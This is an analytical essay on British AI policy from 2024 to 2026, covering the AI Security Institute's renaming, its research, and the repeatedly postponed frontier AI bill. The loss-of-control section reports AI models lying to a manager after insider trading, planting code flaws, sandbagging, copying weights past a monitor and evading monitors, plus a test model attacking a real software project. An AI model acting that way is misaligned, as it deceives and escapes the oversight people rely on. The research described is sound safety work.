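Meyer thought the change was part of a British strategy of "falling into lockstep" with President Trump, who had rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI within days of returning to office. Computing likewise suspected that Britain, like the United States, now wanted innovation "without being hobbled by regulation". The timing and Kyle's mention of freedom of speech both support this reading. The Institute's founding document and first evaluation plan cover bias and disinformation, but neither lists freedom of speech as a subject, so Kyle was ruling out work that the Institute had not announced. This makes more sense if he had an American audience in mind. Many American conservatives regarded "AI safety" as a cover for censorship, and at the same conference that day, Vance accused European governments, including Britain's, of retreating from free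 speech.

Kyle only partly followed the American position, though. Three days after Vance had refused to talk about AI safety, Kyle devoted part of his speech to the danger of losing control of AI. The wording of the announcement looks partly designed to please Washington, but that is weak evidence of whether the Institute's work changed.

Hogarth gave a simpler explanation in the press release: "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security." He described the new team and the closer ties with the national security community as the next stage of the same work. This was also his answer to the critics, most of whom spoke later. Some earlier evidence supports him. *Our First Year*, written in November 2024 by the Institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reported that the Institute had evaluated 16 models and that its tests covered cyberattacks, chemical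 and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and "the impacts on society". It said the Institute concentrated on "the gravest of risks", and it did not mention bias.

"From the start" is still an overstatement. When the UK government launched the Institute in 2023, it promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the Institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. Three months later, one of the three case studies in the Institute's first account of its evaluations was about bias (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Its researchers had invented profiles of teenagers with different interests and asked a language model to recommend careers for them, changing only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended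 becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74% of the time. The Institute had designed this test itself because it wanted to measure bias that could affect what someone earns.

Critics thought the government was abandoning this kind of work. The Independent reported that Birtwistle, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with them. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development". Meyer went further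 and wrote that the AI Security Institute was no longer monitoring societal risks at all.

### Research on loss of control since the renaming

In early 2024 the Institute relied heavily on outside partners to show how AI might escape control. METR, an American research group, supplied an example of an AI agent told to steal a student's login details. The agent planned the scam and researched the victim but could not complete every step. Apollo Research, a British group, put a model in charge of a simulated share portfolio and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied to its manager about it afterwards. In a third demonstration, by Redwood Research, a weaker model checked code written by a stronger one and missed about half of the flaws the stronger model had planted. The AI Safety Institute presented these as demonstrations, not proper evaluations.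 By then it had started to recruit its own specialists. *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) announced that Geoffrey Irving would be one of its research directors. He had led a Google DeepMind team working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

The AI Security Institute set out a much larger programme in *Our Research Agenda*, which techUK (2025) described to its members on 6 May 2025, less than three months after the renaming. The first three of the agenda's six risk areas are cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could serve medicine or weapons) and criminal misuse, as the new name suggests. But the fourth is autonomous systems, and two further teams work on alignment and on what researchers call control.

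The autonomous systems team had built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet without help. In one, the model has to do a legitimate job while sending out a copy of a model's weights without a second AI system noticing. The team also planned to study sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test. If a model can do this reliably, testing it before release, which is the Institute's main activity, reveals little about what it can do.

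The Institute's research on control and alignment doesn't fit Meyer's impression that it had stopped worrying about AI running amok. Control researchers assume that a model may not share its operators' aims, and look for restrictions and monitoring that would still keep it from doing serious harm. The Institute's control team had built close imitations of the software environments inside AI companies, where an agent working against its operators would have the best opportunities to steal secrets or sabotage safety research. The team planned to use them to test how well different restrictions and monitors work. The alignment team wanted to keep AI systems honest "as they scale past AGI to superintelligence", that is, beyond human ability. One method it was studying was debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question too hard for a human judge to settle alone. A dishonest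 debater can quickly construct an argument so tangled that an honest one would need exponentially longer to refute it, and the team hoped to find a way round this.

The Institute's grants changed in the same direction. In October 2024 it offered researchers up to £200,000 each to study how society could withstand deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* gives the scheme's funding as £4 million, rising to £8.5 million. The first fund under the new name opened in March 2025 with the same maximum grant. It aimed to protect critical industries, prevent misuse and "ensure oversight and control" of highly capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new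 Challenge Fund*.

A larger fund, the Alignment Project, followed in July. It offered researchers anywhere in the world grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million worth of computing time. Kyle said that alignment was "at the heart of the work the Institute has been leading since day one", as quoted in Government Transformation's *UK leads global push on safe AI with £15m Alignment Project*. The fund began with £15 million and had reached £27 million when the AI Security Institute announced the first 60 grants. Some of this money came from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several charitable funders. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier, so paying for alignment research did not put Britain at odds with Washington.

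In 2026 the Institute studied whether anyone would notice an AI agent misbehaving. Companies commonly use one model to monitor another by reading both its actions and the reasoning it writes down. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities to explain how this supervision might weaken. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the Institute published on 2 December 2026, reports results from its own tests of unreleased models. It describes models that increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and that can, when asked, better control what the reasoning reveals. Recent models that the testers told to break out of a weak simulated enclosure also evaded a monitor more often if it saw only their actions. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends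 in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The researchers also wrote that "alignment is not solved", which suggests that the Institute had not narrowed its work to fighting crime.

By then the Institute had experienced the problem itself. After the July incident it paused its most dangerous cyber tests, tightened limits on the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing around the beginning of October, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In this case the closer ties with the security agencies helped the Institute deal with a failure of control. The Institute also took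 the subject to the top of government. On 30 November the prime minister, by then Andy Burnham, read to a committee of MPs from a letter in which the Institute warned that companies were "using AI to build their next models", according to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

The renaming probably did not cause this growth. Irving had joined a year earlier, and models became far better at acting on their own between 2024 and 2026, so an institute with the old name might well have done the same work. The record does support Kyle's claim that he was not giving up on risks from the models themselves.

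### Bias and other societal harms

Meyer was also wrong that the Institute had stopped looking at society. The research agenda includes a team on human influence, which studies how AI might persuade, manipulate or deceive people, and a team on "societal resilience", described as a new activity for 2025. In July 2025 the second team chose four priorities, set out in the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*:

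- dependence on AI for critical decisions, such as running an energy grid;
- emotional dependence on chatbots, especially among young people;
- fraud and other crime;
- instability in financial markets when many AI agents trade at once.

The team was also interested in jobs, the quality of public information, and the use of AI in schools, healthcare and the courts. The Institute later published in *Science* a large study of how chatbots persuade people, which it still featured on its home page in late 2026. That year it also studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, and tested whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

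Neither the agenda's six areas nor these four priorities include bias. Birtwistle was right on this point, and the Institute excluded bias as the documents of February 2025 had stated. It is harder to judge how much the Institute gave up. After the careers experiment it had already said that its next studies of society would focus on psychological effects and on what people come to believe, and nine months later Ilott and Leung had nothing to report on bias. The exclusion may therefore have ended work that was already fading, though it also prevented anyone from reviving it.

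Kyle's letter to Onwurah partly answered Birtwistle's question about who would do the work instead. DSIT was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination, and through its AI assurance programme, meant to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. Both deal with AI as it is built into products and used. Kyle did not suggest that either would examine a frontier model before its release. Outsiders can repeat something like the careers experiment on a model that is already on sale, but only the Institute had regular access to models early enough to tell a developer about the problem before launch. The reasoning behind the ministers' own example of the biased recruitment tool implied that bias was a fault worth looking for in the underlying model.

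The announcement also drew a clearer line between security and social harm than the Institute's work did. The criminal misuse team's work includes asking models for help with crimes such as embezzlement and grading whether they refuse, help a little or help a lot. The Institute published its account of this work, *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, under the heading of societal resilience, which placed Kyle's new priority alongside much of the older interest in society. The Institute also kept using the word "safety". Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described the Institute as an organisation for "AI safety and security research", and nine of its staff appear in the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

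### The American institute

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Kyle had renamed the British institute almost four months earlier, so he was not copying the American decision, though he may have guessed that the United States would make a similar change.

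Lutnick was openly hostile to what the old institute stood for. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also told the centre to defend American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments, which could easily include a British duty to submit American models for testing. Kyle had not criticised any regulation, and at least officially he still intended to introduce AI legislation.

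The work of the two bodies was more similar than the speeches were. Lutnick kept voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and he told the centre to examine foreign models, as Kyle had told the Institute to do. The centre published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic described how the American and British teams had found weaknesses in their systems. But Lutnick's announcement did not name loss of control, which Kyle had called potentially catastrophic, among the risks to be tested.

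Neither man needed a legislative vote, because neither institute had a statutory basis. Ten weeks after promising MPs a law to stop ministers meddling with the Institute, Kyle changed its name and removed a subject from its remit, and told Parliament afterwards.

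## The bill is postponed, widened and left out, February 2025 to May 2026

On 24 February 2025, the day Kyle explained the Institute's new name to Parliament, the Guardian reported that the short bill would not appear before the summer. Ministers had meant to publish it before Christmas. The newspaper's Labour sources said the government wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Two weeks earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration.

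If ministers wanted to align with the United States, a summer date for the bill made some sense. In January Trump had given his officials 180 days to write an AI action plan, so British ministers could not know what the American policy would be until July. Kyle had not yet broken a public promise either, since in November 2024 he had said only that legislation would come in the next year. But by the summer ministers had a different plan.

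### The comprehensive bill

The Guardian's *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more 'comprehensive' bill* (7 June 2025) reported that ministers had put off regulation by at least a year because they now planned a "bumper bill" covering both the safety of AI and its use of copyrighted material. The bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which eventually took place in May 2026. Since a bill normally takes months to get through both Houses, no developer was likely to face a legal duty before 2027.

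In their first months in office, ministers had insisted on a "highly targeted" law. Kyle was now adding copyright, the most contested of the subjects that peers had pressed Baroness Jones about in July 2024. Ministers never published the comprehensive bill, so it isn't clear whether it would have kept the duty to submit models for testing or the Institute's independence.

Neither postponement came with a formal announcement. Both reached the public through newspaper reports, and officially the government still intended to legislate.

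### The dispute over training on protected works

To train a model, a developer copies enormous quantities of text, images or music and adjusts the model until it can predict or imitate them. Much of this material is under copyright, which lets its owner decide who may copy it. The law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) that copying copyrighted works in Britain to train a commercial model requires a licence. Developers have long wanted a copyright exception for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large collections of material. Writers, musicians and publishers want developers to ask permission before copying their work and to pay for using it.

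The Conservative government had already failed twice to settle the matter. In 2023 it abandoned a plan to change the law in developers' favour after the creative industries objected, and its talks on a voluntary code then broke down, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Labour tried again with a consultation that ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 (UK Government, *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It opened two weeks after Kyle described the short bill to the Commons technology committee and closed the day after the Guardian reported the first delay.

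The consultation offered four options. Ministers said they preferred the one that would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless its owner had opted out. Wilkins (2026) notes in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* that the consultation drew 11,520 responses. The overwhelming majority of respondents wanted AI companies to pay for their training data, and very few supported any new copyright exception.

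Meanwhile, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer and former film director, wanted AI companies to disclose which works they had trained on. The Lords repeatedly added such a duty to an unrelated government bill on the handling and sharing of data, and the Commons repeatedly removed it. According to Pinsent Masons, MPs accepted the government's argument that Parliament should consider copyright and AI as a whole, in a separate legislative process. The Lords eventually gave way, and the bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025.

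The Act committed ministers to a timetable but did not change copyright law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, an interim statement that the Act required, explains that the technology secretary had nine months to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. The press had reported the plan for a comprehensive AI bill twelve days before the Act passed. A separate legislative process would need a bill, and ministers had already promised one on AI.

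### Why the safety rules had to wait

Combining the two subjects was defensible. Peers had just attached copyright amendments to a bill about data, and it would have been even easier to attach them to a bill about AI developers. Amendments must be relevant to the bill, so careful drafting might have kept copyright out of a short bill on testing, but ministers could not be sure of that. A single bill would also have used less parliamentary time than two.

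Because the bill covered both safety and copyright, slower progress on copyright delayed all of it. By November 2024 ministers had settled the outline of the safety half, which would make existing promises binding on a handful of companies, several of which already gave the Institute access. On copyright, they had to divide money and control between AI companies and the creative industries, and the option they preferred turned out not to work. Kendall's written statement, *Copyright and AI Progress* (UK Parliament, 2026), puts the creative industries' contribution to the economy at £146 billion.

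Officials explained why to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 13 January 2026, in a hearing that *AI and copyright* (2026) records. Ollie Ilott, the Institute's former director and by then DSIT's interim director general for AI, said that an opt-out puts the burden on copyright owners, which is hard on a writer or musician working alone. But if opting out is very easy and everybody withdraws their work, the exception gives developers nothing to train on.

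Attaching an opt-out to the work itself is also difficult. Ilott imagined writing a blog post that reviews a novel and quotes a paragraph from it. Nothing in the page's code marks which paragraph is the novelist's, so if the novelist has opted out, a program collecting text for training cannot detect that the opt-out covers the quotation. Publishers worried that keeping their articles out of AI training might also remove them from Google's search results, which bring them readers, and that this could destroy their business.

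Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told the peers that "it was a mistake to start with a preferred model" and that the government did not have a workable opt-out proposal. Liz Kendall, by then the technology secretary, added that many AI companies, large and small, had not supported the option either. Other countries had no ready solution. India was considering a compulsory royalty, which would let developers use any work for a set fee, but creators in Britain disliked this because they would lose the right to refuse.

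The two ministers described their approach as a "reset". They had set up four working groups, on technical standards, transparency, licensing and wider protections for creators, and Nandy saw some agreement forming. Most participants thought companies should negotiate their own licences and that only government could require transparency. The ministers would not say what they would do next, and Kendall said she was not sure the March report should name a preferred option.

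Kendall published the report on 18 March 2026, the day of the nine-month deadline. It did not back any of the four options. Ministers shelved the opt-out plan and ruled out a broad exception. Simmons & Simmons summarised the report as supporting licensing and transparency while leaving the law unchanged, and pointed out that the uncertainty had lasted through five years of consultation.

A law could have required companies to submit models for testing without solving any of these problems. The data bill, despite its trouble over copyright, took about eight months from introduction in October 2024 to royal assent. A short safety bill introduced in July 2025 and moving at the same pace would have become law in March 2026, before the parliamentary session ended. Because safety was part of the comprehensive bill, it could not go forward until ministers had reported on copyright, and when they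 did, they had no copyright policy ready to put into a bill.

### Kendall rejects a big bill

Kendall, previously the work and pensions secretary, had taken over from Kyle in September 2025, when the prime minister, Keir Starmer, moved him to the business department. On 3 December, a year to the day after Kyle had promised the Commons technology committee a statutory Institute, she appeared before the same committee for the first time. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked for her priorities, and Kendall named economic growth, better public services, and a combination of children's safety online and skills for work (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Secretary of State*, 2025). She did not list frontier AI, and she said her priorities were "completely in alignment" with Kyle's.

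The AI bill came up only at the end of the hearing, which had already overrun. Allison Gardner had been asking about AI assurance, the checking of AI products for safety and fairness, which the government hoped private companies would offer. Onwurah then asked for a yes or no on whether there would be an AI bill before the country had this assurance. Kendall replied that she would need to take measures on growth, regulation and protecting children. She said she had in mind particular areas that might need action, not "a big all-encompassing Bill".

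"That sounds like a no," Onwurah said, and moved on to the next question.

Kendall was giving a hurried answer to a yes-or-no question, so it would be unfair to read too much into it. Taken literally, she rejected only the comprehensive bill. She said she preferred a measure aimed at one specific area, which fairly describes the short bill that the comprehensive one had replaced, and she could have used the same reasoning to revive the short bill. But she didn't mention the Institute's legal status or the testing of frontier models, and her examples of areas that might need a law were all about other things.

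In one of those examples, Kendall had asked her officials whether the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law on illegal and harmful content, covered every AI chatbot. They found that it did not. She told the committee that she would legislate if closing the gap required it, and three months later she had a bill she could use to do so.

### MPs and peers ask for a law

Any member of either House can introduce a private member's bill, though few become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time. Lord Holmes of Richmond, the Conservative peer who had asked about musicians and writers in July 2024, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in March 2025, a week after the first reported delay. An earlier version had passed the Lords in May 2024 but fell when Sunak called the election.

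Holmes proposed a new AI Authority, which would check that existing regulators were dealing with AI, look for gaps between them and approve independent auditors. Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI would have to appoint a responsible officer and let those auditors examine their systems. Anyone training a model would have to give the authority a record of the data and protected works they had used. His bill was much wider than the short bill. It applied to ordinary businesses as well as a few developers, and it combined safety with copyright. But it had no equivalent of the short bill's main duty, to show a frontier model to the government's testers before release. A supporter of mandatory testing could reasonably have seen Holmes's bill as a way to put pressure on ministers rather than a substitute for their bill. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in April 2026.

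Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP and former engineer, secured a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, a week after Kendall's hearing. It took place in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, where MPs can question a minister but cannot vote on the subject. Dawn Butler, who had pressed Clifford in 2023 on how firm the companies' promises were, chaired the debate, which is recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Westminster Hall* (2025).

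Mohamed wanted an AI bill urgently, with support from all parties. He said the Institute's testing was essential but relied on the companies' goodwill. One of his examples was Anthropic's disclosure the month before that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. The public knew about this because Anthropic chose to publish it. That supports relying on responsible companies, but it also illustrates Mohamed's point about goodwill, because another company might have kept quiet.

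Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister, came closest to asking for what her party had promised. She wanted a date for the bill and asked whether it would require evaluations of frontier models before release and transparency from companies about safety. She also disputed the government's view that the companies were keeping to their international agreements. Kyle had never publicly named a company that had broken them, so she was challenging the main argument for leaving the arrangement alone. Shockat Adam, an independent, asked for a stronger statutory remit for the Institute and called the absence of an AI bill in that session "profoundly disappointing". He expected a British bill to face the same lobbying that had defeated an AI safety bill in California.

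Onwurah based her warning on her time at Ofcom, the communications regulator, when Britain decided not to regulate the internet for fear of stifling innovation. The result, she said, was a market dominated by a few large companies, with less innovation and less safety than people might have wanted. Kyle had made a similar argument about social media in February 2024. Onwurah said that Kendall, the technology secretary, had promised in evidence the week before to legislate wherever it was needed but had not committed to an AI bill, and that the committee would hold Kendall to that promise.

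One speaker, the Liberal Democrat Martin Wrigley, opposed a law on the models themselves, which he compared to regulating the wheel instead of the car. He thought that AI mostly made old harms quicker and cheaper to commit, and that Parliament should regulate what people do with it. That approach works well for fraud or fake images, where the user is the obvious person to punish. It is less convincing for a flaw in the model itself, which can affect every product built on it. The Conservative government had conceded this in February 2024.

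Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, accused Labour of delay and said that uncertainty was discouraging investment. He claimed that Kendall had suggested there would be no general AI law before the next election, which overstated her position because she had given no dates. He warned against following the European Union's approach and did not ask for compulsory testing. Members of several parties had asked for a bill, but they wanted it to do different things.

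Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister for AI, replied that ministers believed regulators should deal with "the vast majority of AI" at the point of use. He listed the laws that already applied, including data protection, equality and competition law. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP and equality lawyer, interrupted to say she knew of no British case on the kind of algorithmic bias she had described, and doubted the existing rules would produce one. Narayan offered to look at any gaps she could identify.

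On the bill, he said that "the Government do not speculate on legislation" and that he could not predict future sessions. Ministers would keep Parliament informed about the timing of "any consultation" before "any legislation". The government had promised "binding regulation" in its manifesto, and its technology secretary had said in July 2024 that a consultation would begin "shortly", but seventeen months later there had been none on frontier AI. In that time the government had consulted on copyright and asked AI companies where regulation was hindering their growth.

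### "Case by case"

Jones, the minister who had defended the short bill in July 2024, had left the government by March 2026 and sat on the Lords Science and Technology Committee. When Kendall gave evidence there on 3 March, Jones asked whether ministers still intended to put the Institute on a statutory footing, which had been her own policy. If they did not, she asked, how could the Institute step in to stop the danger spreading if it found something really dangerous (Science and Technology Committee, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026)?

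Emran Mian, by then DSIT's most senior civil servant, answered for the department. In November 2023 he had told MPs that he saw no evidence that regulators lacked powers. He now said the government was relying on collaboration with the companies, before and after release, and that this had been "very successful so far". He said companies had responded well to the Institute's advice and strengthened their safeguards, but much of the discussion had to stay private because it involved classified or commercially sensitive material. Ministers would keep checking whether existing rules needed strengthening, he added, and already had a cyber security bill in Parliament.

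Mian did not answer Jones's second question, which was about a company that does not cooperate. In that case, the Institute could only warn the company and ministers. Mian's description of the companies' behaviour may well be accurate, but the public could not check how successful the collaboration had been because, by Mian's own account, much of it was secret.

Jones then asked whether the plan was to proceed "case by case, rather than have an overall statutory responsibility". Kendall agreed, and said they were "definitely looking at individual cases" where AI was visibly causing problems. This exchange was calmer than the one in December and was about the Institute itself, so it is much better evidence that ministers had given up the 2024 policy, at least for the time being. Kendall did not say she had dropped it for good. She praised the Institute as world-leading and credited Sunak with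 founding it.

She was thinking of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026 it had produced sexual images of women and children without their consent on Musk's social network, X. Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, and ministers brought a new offence into force the same week. Kendall told the peers that Ofcom could have fined the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or had the service blocked in Britain, and that Grok's behaviour had changed. She would now use the Crime and Policing Bill to extend the rules on illegal content to chatbots the Act did not cover, and a separate bill on children to take further powers.

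This was an achievement, and quick by the standards of AI legislation. It is also some evidence that Britain can influence a foreign AI company, which Lord Duncan of Springbank questioned at the same hearing when he asked whether Kendall would ban American companies that refused to comply. But ministers had that leverage because Parliament had passed a law in 2023 that included penalties. If xAI had refused to let the Institute test its next model, no law would have allowed anyone to fine or block it.

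Kendall's approach also means waiting until a problem is visible before acting. This may be tolerable for offensive images, since the law can catch up after the first cases, though the first victims will already have been harmed. Pre-release testing exists for dangers such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, where the first case might be a catastrophe.

### The King's Speech of May 2026

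By then the next target, the King's Speech due in May, was already in doubt. The Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that officials no longer expected the speech to include an AI bill, because ministers were reconsidering copyright and wanted more evidence. Any changes "may be pushed into next year", meaning 2027, according to a summary of the report by PYMNTS, a business news site. The speech did not include an AI bill.

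Full Fact's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) gives 29 April 2026 as the end of Labour's first parliamentary session. The session had lasted more than 21 months, which is unusually long, and it ended without an AI bill. The 2024 speech had not named an AI bill, so there was none to declare lost. Tech Monitor reported that in November 2024 Kyle had promised a bill in that session. If he had promised one only within that parliament, he himself had not broken a promise.

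The King opened the new session on 13 May. The UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) contains no AI bill or mention of artificial intelligence, dropping even the vague promise of 2024. In its *Regulatory Outlook* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke counted 37 planned bills and found no plans for further regulation of AI, on copyright or anything else. In *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, Jones (2026), of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, listed technology-related bills, including ones on cyber security, health data, digital identity and facial recognition.

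| When | Promise or reported plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Consultation on frontier AI law "shortly" | None by December 2025 |
| Summer 2024 | Short bill ready by the end of 2024 | Never published |
| February 2025 | Bill no earlier than summer 2025 | Comprehensive bill planned instead |
| June 2025 | Comprehensive bill, not before the next King's Speech | No AI bill in the speech of 13 May 2026 |
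| June 2025 | Copyright report within nine months | Published on the last day, 18 March 2026 |
| Early 2026 | Any legislation perhaps in 2027 | No bill by early December 2026 |

Ministers met only the copyright report deadline, which was also the only one of these deadlines set in an Act of Parliament.

The speech did contain a bill that would affect AI, although the King did not say so. The Regulating for Growth Bill would let ministers set up "sandboxes", supervised trials in which a business tests a new product while some of the usual rules are relaxed. According to the UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), ministers could modify or suspend existing laws for a trial and, if it went well, quickly make the change permanent. The notes give medicines, self-steering ships and AI among their examples, and mention "cross-cutting AI sandboxes" that would span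 several industries.

Suppose a rule written for human radiologists prevents a hospital from relying on AI to read routine scans. Nearly 750,000 imaging cases in the past year had waited more than four weeks for a report, according to the notes. Under the bill, ministers could lift the rule for a few hospitals while a regulator watched the results. If the AI missed too many tumours, the trial would end and the rule would apply again. If patients did better, ministers could change the rule for every hospital.

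The notes say that the bill "is not about deregulation" and promise safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights. Ministers clearly expected most of the changes to loosen rules, though a well-run trial can teach a regulator much about a technology it doesn't understand and may show that a rule needs tightening. The bill would also strengthen regulators' duty to consider economic growth and let ministers tell them what growth should mean in their field. In support, the notes say that nearly a third of the leaders of British AI start-ups were thinking of moving abroad because of "regulatory complexity and capital constraints". That figure combines two complaints, so it doesn't show how many would have stayed if the rules were simpler but money was just as hard to find.

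The sandboxes would also apply at a different point from Labour's promised law. They concern products that someone wants to use in a hospital, on a ship or in an office, where ministers could relax existing rules. Developers had no duty to submit a frontier model for testing before release, so there was no such requirement to relax.

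## A new prime minister and renewed pressure for a law, June to October 2026

In June 2026, a month after a King's Speech that included no AI bill, Keir Starmer's government announced £115 million for an AI incident centre and for biosecurity (protection against dangerous diseases and biological weapons). The money would help the state cope with the harm a powerful model might do, but the announcement imposed no duty on the companies that build them.

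Ministers may have privately considered more than that. In September, after Starmer had left office, the Guardian reported that his government had explored making pre-release testing compulsory and that the work had lapsed. The plan would have revived the main duty of the short bill, which Kendall seemed to have given up by March. No draft appeared, so it is unclear whether this was a serious proposal or a few officials sketching options.

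Kendall last appeared before the Commons technology committee as technology secretary on 8 July. The transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), records 105 questions over about two hours. None of them concerned a frontier AI law, pre-release testing or the Institute, and Kendall did not raise these subjects herself. Asked for her most significant achievements, she named support for British AI companies, a ban on social media for under-16s and her work for women in technology. Ministers rarely volunteer unfinished policy, so her silence is no evidence against the Guardian's story, though it suggests that testing was not foremost in her mind.

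At the hearing, Kendall also seemed willing to legislate on technology. She gave companies three months to stop children taking and sharing nude pictures of themselves, and threatened a law if they failed. She called Parliament's process "unbelievably and probably unacceptably slow", because the Online Safety Act had taken eight years and was still not fully in force. As one remedy, she suggested a regular vote, like the one MPs have on taxes every year, but she did not want ministers to gain powers to change the law without proper scrutiny. A frontier AI Act would face the same difficulty, since its thresholds would need updating far more often than Parliament could pass new Acts to change them.

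In March, Emran Mian, DSIT's most senior civil servant, had called the government's collaboration with AI companies "very successful". Onwurah later reminded him that phone companies had made voluntary agreements before they began switching off the old analogue network, and said that vulnerable people had died as a consequence. Mian conceded that this arrangement had not been "crunchy enough" to make sure the companies took the right steps. His answer was a more detailed charter with quarterly monitoring, which still falls short of a legal duty.

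### Burnham breaks up the technology department

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister that summer. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) thought his challenge would be balancing domestic priorities with a more difficult international situation. By early September, Burnham had abolished DSIT. The business department took over science and innovation and added both to its name, while the culture department, under Lisa Nandy, became the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

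The AI brief went to Kanishka Narayan, who had answered for the government in the Westminster Hall debate of December 2025. He moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government for the prime minister, and also held a post in the business department. Burnham let him attend cabinet. Narayan later presented this as proof that Britain took AI seriously, but Burnham had said he needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI, according to Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*.

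The change did not clearly raise AI's standing in government. Narayan, the minister who knew the subject best, now sat at the cabinet table, close to the prime minister. But he was still a minister of state, a rank below secretary of state, and no secretary of state now had AI as a main responsibility.

The Institute seems to have followed Narayan to the Cabinet Office. Byrne (2026) sent Narayan, at the Cabinet Office, a copy of *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete. The Cabinet Office also led the publication of the Institute's news in October. Because the Institute had no basis in statute, Burnham could move it between departments as easily as Kyle had renamed it.

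Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons business committee, had written on 7 September to complain. His committee had asked in July to meet the Institute for an inquiry into AI and the future of work. The reply took almost two months and proposed a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. Byrne told de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The Act that Kyle once promised could have set out the Institute's duties to MPs, along with companies' duties to the Institute.

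A frontier AI bill would now most naturally start with Narayan, whose officials would instruct the government lawyers who draft legislation. But he would need agreement from more powerful colleagues, including the business secretary, who ran his other department, and Nandy, who was dealing with online harms and had shared the copyright problem with Kendall. Burnham also set up an AI taskforce that could in principle settle disagreements between departments, but the government said little publicly about what the taskforce would do.

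### Anthropic launches a model the Institute has not tested

On 16 June a government minister told the House of Lords that the Institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a copy of the official record, shows. On 1 September Anthropic launched its next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to approved partners only, without letting the Institute test it first.

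The Financial Times reported this about a week later. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. The newspaper's sources described concern in Whitehall and at the Institute, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The concern was reasonable because in July Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during one of the Institute's own tests. This gave the Institute a strong reason to examine the successor.

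Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time the Institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. But if Politico was right in 2024, Anthropic had already released Claude 3 without giving the Institute access. A safer claim is that this was the first known break in the company's cooperation since it began in June 2024.

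Without statutory powers, the Institute could do little beyond asking Anthropic to reconsider, or having ministers ask on its behalf. When a company sells a model to the public, the Institute can test it after release like any other customer, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to partners Anthropic approved.

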